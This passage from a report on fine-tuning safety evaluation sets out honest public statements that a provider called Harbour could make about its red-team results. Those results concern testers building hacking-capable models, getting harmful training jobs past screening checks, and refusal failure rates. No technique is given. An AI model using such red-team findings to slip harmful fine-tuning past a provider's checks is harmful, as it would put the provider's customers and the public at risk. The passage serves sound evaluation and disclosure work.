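Harbour must also be free to act on a bad result. OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but makes an exception if safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Without a similar exception in its contracts, Harbour could discover a dangerous attack and still owe its customers months of service.

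### What the provider could publish

Each result supports only a limited claim. The table gives a statement that Harbour could honestly publish for each of its results, and for three others it might have had.

| Result | Honest statement |
|---|---|
| First search: the worst model is below the threshold but within the margin | "Our testers made a model that scored 0.34 on our hacking test. This is too close to our danger threshold of 0.40, so we have not opened the service under these limits." |
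| Second search: the worst model is below the margin | "Three experts with $100,000, six weeks and 60 jobs made no model that we confirmed above 0.22. Our danger threshold is 0.40. A more capable attacker might do better." |
| First sample: four failures | "Four of 300 randomly chosen customers' models failed our refusal test. The true rate could be as high as 3%. We have changed a default setting." |
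| Second sample: no failures | "None of 299 randomly chosen models failed our refusal test, so we are 95% confident that the failure rate under current defaults is below 1%. This result does not cover deliberate misuse." |
| Dangerous only with screening off | "Customers could make a dangerous model if our checks failed. Our testers did not get one past the checks in 60 attempts." |
| Dangerous with screening on | "Our testers made a dangerous model using the same access as customers. The service will stay closed until we have fixed this and tested it again." |
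| Base model already dangerous | "This model is dangerous without its safeguards. Only vetted customers can train it, and our testers spent 500 hours trying to get a harmful job past our checks without success." |

Harbour should date each statement and name the base model, because the statement may no longer hold after a change that requires a retest. Harbour could not claim from any of these results that customers are unable to make a dangerous model.

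Harbour should be just as careful about high scores. Wallace and colleagues treated poor results on their hacking tests as strong evidence that a model lacked skills needed to carry out cyberattacks by itself, but they did not treat good results as proof that a model had reached the High threshold. If a tuned model scored 0.45 on Harbour's test, Harbour could say that the score was above its threshold and that it was keeping the service closed as a precaution. It would need more evidence to say that the model could break into a well-defended company.
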